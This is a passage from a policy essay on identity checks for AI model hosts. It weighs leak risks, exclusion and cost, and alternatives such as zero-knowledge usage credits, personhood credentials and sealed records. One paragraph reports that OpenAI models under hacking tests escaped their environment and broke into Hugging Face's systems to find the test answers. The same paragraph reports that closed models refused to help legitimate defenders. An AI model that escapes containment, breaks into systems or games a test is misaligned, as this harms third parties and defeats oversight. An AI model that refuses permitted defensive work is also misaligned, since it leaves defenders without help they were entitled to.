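The test can't show what share of hosts leak, because it detects a leak only when someone acts on what they read. A host that stored every prompt and did nothing with them would have passed. But the test shows that several hosts failed to protect the data they already had, and an identity check would give them more to protect. A thief who steals a prompt sent through a router usually gets no name with it, unless the user typed one. If each host also held a passport scan for the account, one break-in could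 expose both the prompts and the user's identity.

That is another reason to run the check at the router, as in the tiered scheme described earlier, although thieves would then mainly target the router.

### When identity documents leak

Coinbase, which handles OpenRouter's USDC payments, has already had customers' identity documents stolen. In May 2025 it disclosed that criminals had bribed customer support agents abroad to copy customers' data (Geudens, 2026, *How KYC and AML laws fuel identity theft in the AI age*). The data included images of government identity documents, contact details, parts of Social Security numbers, account balances and transaction histories. Coinbase said the theft affected fewer than 1% of its monthly users and promised to reimburse them. The thieves got no passwords, and customers could not have prevented the theft by securing their own accounts.

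Geudens writes for a newsletter that opposes these identity laws, but Coinbase itself disclosed the theft. Geudens is also right that a customer can change a stolen password but not a date of birth or a face. One breach doesn't establish how often such thefts happen, but it shows that encryption helps little when the thief bribes someone whose job includes opening the files. A small host would have fewer people to watch for bribery than Coinbase did.

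Small hosts can also miss warnings about their security. According to Miller, a software developer had reported before November's break-in at Phala that customers' traffic was passing through software left in a test mode. A host less interested in privacy than Phala might do a worse job of protecting copies of customers' passports.

Hosts can reduce the risk by keeping less identity data. A specialist company could check the document and tell the host only that the customer passed. The host would then have no images to lose, although the specialist might have millions. The risk also depends on how long records must be kept. American and European banks must keep identity records for five years after an account closes, and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required two. Neither American nor European banking law requires a passport scan in every case, as Geudens concedes, so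 legislators could require verification without requiring anyone to keep a scan.

### People the check would keep out

Identity checks at hosts would exclude some honest users because the checking company doesn't recognise their documents or can't match their photograph, or because they refuse to send a passport to a company they have only just found. These problems would be more common than having no ID at all. The World Bank estimated in the early 2020s that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, but most of them probably don't use AI models through an API.

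Even a small failure rate affects many people, because honest users far outnumber misusers. Suppose a router has a million users, 1,000 of whom would misuse a model, and the check stops 90 of those (9%, the starting figure in the earlier calculation). If 2% of the 999,000 honest users can't or won't pass the check, the router loses about 20,000 of them, or 222 for every misuser the check stops.

Tiered access lowers the number of honest users lost per misuser stopped more than a better document scanner would. If only 1% of honest users ever make a request that requires a document, the loss falls to about 200 people, or roughly two for each misuser stopped. This assumes that the narrower check still catches the same 90 misusers, which depends on how well the host recognises dangerous requests. These numbers are illustrative, but any plausible ones would give a similar result because honest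 users so greatly outnumber misusers.

### The bill for a small host

Wybitul gives a figure of nearly $2 per check, which is small next to the hundreds of dollars a month that some customers spend. But if only one in 20 people who sign up ever pays, a host that checks everybody spends nearly $40 for each paying customer it gains. At Moonshot's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro, that is all the revenue from 4 million tokens of output, and the host still has to pay for its GPUs. Checking customers only when they first pay would lower the cost to nearly $2 per paying customer, but free users would remain unverified.

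Fixed costs favour large hosts. Somebody has to maintain a written identification program, answer the government's questions and deal with customers who fail the checks. If that costs $200,000 a year, a host with 2,000 paying customers spends $100 on each, while one with 2 million spends ten cents. A rule that applied equally to all hosts could therefore push customers towards the largest ones.

On the day comments closed on the 2024 proposal, Allison and Triolo (2024) raised similar worries in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*. They warned that cloud companies might need new ways of collecting data and would have to rely on customers' own accounts of how they trained and protected their models. They doubted that the results would be good enough for officials to judge the risks. An earlier attempt at the rules had stalled after companies objected, but Allison and Triolo expected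 the new ones to survive, partly because officials could argue that the AI reporting would at first affect only a handful of rich foreign companies. Officials could not make that argument for a rule on inference, which would affect anyone who queries a hosted model.

Foreign customers might also leave. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Emmanuel Macron in which French AI experts warned that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could strengthen American dominance. They thought the rules might encourage European politicians who already wanted to favour local clouds over American ones. Leaving would be easier for users of open models than for the cloud customers of 2024, because a host in another country can offer the same model. But an honest user who moved might end up with less privacy, because the cheapest alternative could be a reseller like those Dragos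 caught trying stolen logins.

### The July letter and the case for defenders

In 2026 the AI industry campaigned mainly against limits on the models themselves. On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter asking Washington not to restrict open models prematurely. It had 25 signatories at first and 77 by the following Tuesday, including OpenAI and Google, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Two days before the letter, nearly 200 startups had urged the government not to ban Chinese open models, arguing that a ban would raise their costs.

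Many signatories would profit from what they asked for. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz fund companies that find closed models expensive. But part of their argument also applies to hosts. According to the copy of the letter published by Microsoft (2026), attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to find and respond to threats. An identity check would leave the models available but could delay a defender who needed one quickly.

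Anthropic didn't sign, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed three measures, none of which is an identity check for users: tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale copying of closed models through their answers, and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

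The letter's signatories claim that openness helps defenders more than attackers. In Anthropic's statement, Amodei considers the opposite at least as likely and gives biology as an example. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with common materials, while producing a defence takes years even when everything goes well. The letter's claim is more convincing for computer security, where a defender can often fix a flaw within hours of finding it. A host could therefore reasonably apply stricter checks to biology than to programming.

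The signatories' best example came that same month, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face said it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack, ComplexDiscovery reports, because the leading American closed models couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and refused to process the evidence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites the incident as an argument against relying on a few closed models.

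The refusals came from safety training or filters, and Hugging Face could easily have proved who it was. So the episode is better evidence against filters that offer no way to appeal than against identity checks. But a tiered scheme at a host could also hold up defenders. A hospital that pasted the traces of a break-in into a prompt might have to submit documents and wait days for approval. Defenders could apply before they need access, as they can at the closed laboratories. A host could also let an established customer start at once and review the case the next day. Running a model in-house avoids the host's checks, but few hospitals could justify the cost of running one as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

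### Zero-knowledge usage credits

Some of these burdens would disappear if a host could punish abusers without identifying them. *ZK API Usage Credits*, by Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, describes the most detailed design of this kind for paid AI access. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain on which the scheme would run. A customer would pay once and then send many requests. The host would know that each request was paid for, but not which customer sent it or whether two requests came from the same customer.

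The scheme relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It also uses hashes, the one-way codes described earlier. It works as follows:

1. **Deposit.** The customer's software chooses a secret number, *k*, and computes its hash. The customer pays a deposit, *D*, into a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds money and releases it under fixed rules. The contract adds the hash to a public list.
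2. **Proof of remaining credit.** The software numbers its requests 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each number works as a ticket. The most that one request can cost is *C*. With ticket *i*, the software sends a proof that its hash is somewhere on the list and that (*i* + 1) × *C* ≤ *D* + *R*, where *R* is the total of all refunds so far.
3. **One-time tag.** The software derives a number, *a*, from *k* and the ticket number, and sends a hash of *a* as a tag. It also sends *y* = *k* + *a* × *x*, where *x* is a hash of the prompt. The host rejects a tag that has already appeared with a different prompt.
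4. **Refund.** The host answers and works out the actual cost. It signs a refund for the difference from *C*, which the customer's software keeps and counts towards *R*.
5. **Forfeiture.** A customer who uses a ticket twice loses the deposit. A separate stake, *S*, covers prompts that break the host's rules.

The third step exposes cheats. The equation for *y* describes a straight line, and the secret *k* is the point where it crosses the vertical axis. Many lines pass through a single point, so one request reveals nothing about *k*, but a second request on the same ticket gives another point, and two points determine the line. Suppose *k* is 7 and *a* is 3, though real secrets are far too large to guess. A prompt with *x* = 2 gives *y* = 13, and a second with *x* = 5 gives *y* = 22. Anyone who sees both can work out that the slope is (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3 and that *k* = 13 − 3 × 2 = 7.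 They can then claim the deposit and find the hash of *k* on the public list, which leads to the payment.

Refunds make the scheme affordable. Without them, a customer who deposited $100 and was charged the maximum of 20 cents per request could send only 500 requests. A short question to Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about 1.4 cents, so the host would refund 18.6 cents, and the deposit would last for about 7,100 such questions.

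When the host punishes a forbidden prompt, the contract destroys the stake *S* instead of paying it to the host, so the host gains nothing by inventing violations. The contract also publishes the tag so that outsiders can see how often the host punishes prompts. But nobody can trace a tag to a deposit, and Crapis and Buterin don't explain how the contract would know whose stake to destroy. Customers might have to prove, before withdrawing a stake, that none of the punished tags was theirs.

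Forfeiture would discourage repeated abuse more than a single serious crime. If the stake is $50 and the host notices one forbidden prompt in ten, each such prompt costs the sender an average of $5. That would be too expensive for a spammer but would hardly deter someone planning a bank robbery. The host also has to read prompts to find violations, so the scheme hides only users' identities, not their prompts.

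### Can the host still recognise the user?

Several replies to the proposal argue that a host could link requests without breaking the cryptography. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, omarespejel, a former Hugging Face engineer, points out that a host sees how long each answer is, how soon it starts and how quickly it arrives. Across many requests, software could use these patterns to group those that probably came from the same customer.

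One such leak has already occurred in vLLM, a popular program for running models. vLLM stores and reuses intermediate results, so it starts answering sooner when a prompt begins with the same words as an earlier one. Someone timing the responses could tell with almost perfect accuracy whether two requests shared a beginning, even when only eight tokens matched. The developers have fixed that flaw, but any server that reuses earlier work may have a similar leak.

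omarespejel suggests selling answers in a few fixed sizes, such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, so that every request in a class looks the same on the bill. That would also remove the need for refunds, which an anonymous customer can't easily dispute. omarespejel put the cost of unused tokens at 20% to 40%. Another participant in *ZK API Usage Credits* thought it would be closer to a hundredfold, because nobody can predict whether a model will need 100 tokens or 100,000 to think about a problem. For agents, the higher figure seems nearer the truth.

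The deposit can also reveal who the customer is, since it appears on a public blockchain. If somebody deposits $100 and a new series of requests starts minutes later, an observer can guess who sent them. A dishonest customer could also use a ticket twice and try to reclaim the deposit before the host collects its payment. Delaying such claims might prevent this. Other critics doubt that many people want the scheme, or note that the style and subject of prompts often reveal their author.

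Partial protection still has value. One participant gives the example of a person who asks about a local restaurant and, separately, about overthrowing the government of Iran. A provider that can connect the two questions learns where an opponent of that government likes to eat. If timing let the provider link 80% of a person's requests, the sensitive one might still be among the other 20%. A developer has posted a working demonstration of most of the design, but it lacks the anonymous limits and forfeiture that would deal with abuse.

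### Personhood credentials

A host can also limit how many accounts each person opens without learning who that person is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions for a system that does this. The issuer must give each person no more than one credential, and it must be impossible to track the holder across services, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

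A government office, for example, could check a person's passport once and put a credential on their phone. When the person opens an account, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential and gives the host a pseudonym. The phone could compute this pseudonym from a secret in the credential and the host's name. A person always gets the same pseudonym at that host, so the host could block a second free account or a return after a ban. Another host would see a different pseudonym and couldn't match the two.

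That last feature protects privacy, but it also lets a banned user start again at another host. Routers could reduce the problem, because one pseudonym at the router would apply to every host behind it.

Personhood credentials would be most useful against people who open accounts in bulk. Opening 25,000 accounts, the number Alibaba allegedly used at Anthropic, would require the credentials of 25,000 people. A buyer might be able to get them, since the grey market for Claude already exploits people who provide their own biometric data. But the price would rise, and once a host cancelled someone's credential, that person would have nothing left to sell there.

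The system wouldn't stop a person with one genuine credential from asking one dangerous question. It would also shift some burdens to the issuer instead of removing them. People without documents could still fail to get a credential, and the issuer may need records to avoid serving anyone twice. But the user would show a passport to one office instead of every host. If several issuers operate, a person could get one credential from each, so the limit on credentials per person would be the number of issuers that a host accepts.

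### Simpler tools and sealed records

Hosts can limit abuse without collecting names or using new cryptography by requiring an ordinary refundable deposit. At $50 each, 25,000 disposable accounts would tie up $1.25 million. But the deposit also shuts out students and people in poorer countries for whom $50 is a lot of money. If the host keeps forfeited deposits, it has a reason to find fault with customers, which is why Crapis and Buterin would destroy the money.

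Rate limits burden honest users least, but they don't stop a short harmful request. Content monitoring can catch one regardless of who sends it, and is the only measure here that checks for harm directly. But it gives the host a reason to read everything, and MiniMax's experience shows how an automatic safety system can spread what it reads. A filter that checks a prompt without storing it exposes much less, but leaves no record for an investigator.

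Sealed records are meant to make a customer's name available only in serious cases. An identity company checks the customer, encrypts the name and gives the host a pseudonym. Two separate organisations each hold half of the key. If police connect a crime to the pseudonym, they ask a court to order both organisations to help open that one record. Bribing a single support agent, as the thieves did at Coinbase, would not be enough to read the files.

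Sealed records protect customers only as well as the court that can order them opened. A government that persecutes its critics could order this too, so a user might care which country holds the keys. Investigators would also need the host's logs to match a harmful prompt to an account. For a host that must be able to identify people, sealed records still seem better than a folder of passport scans, because they preserve most of the benefit for investigators and a thief who breaks into the host gets no names.

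| Option | What the host learns | What investigators can recover | What abuse it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document kept by the host | Name, document details and linked requests | A name, if they can match the prompt to an account and the document is genuine | Casual misuse and returns after a ban |
| Ordinary deposit | An account and a payment | The payment trail | Disposable accounts and repeated abuse |
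| Zero-knowledge usage credits | That someone has paid, the prompt, and its timing and length | A list of depositors, but normally not which one sent a prompt; double use exposes the deposit | Unpaid use, double use and, if forfeiture works, repeated violations |
| Personhood credential | A pseudonym that works only at that host | Requests under one pseudonym, if the host kept them, but no name | Bulk accounts and returns after a ban |
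| Rate limit | How much each account or address uses | Usage records, if the host kept them | Spam and overloading |
| Content monitoring | What users ask, at least while the filter runs | Flagged prompts, if the host stored them | Single harmful requests that the filter recognises |
| Sealed records | A pseudonym and linked requests | A name, with a court order and a matching account | Much the same as an identity document |
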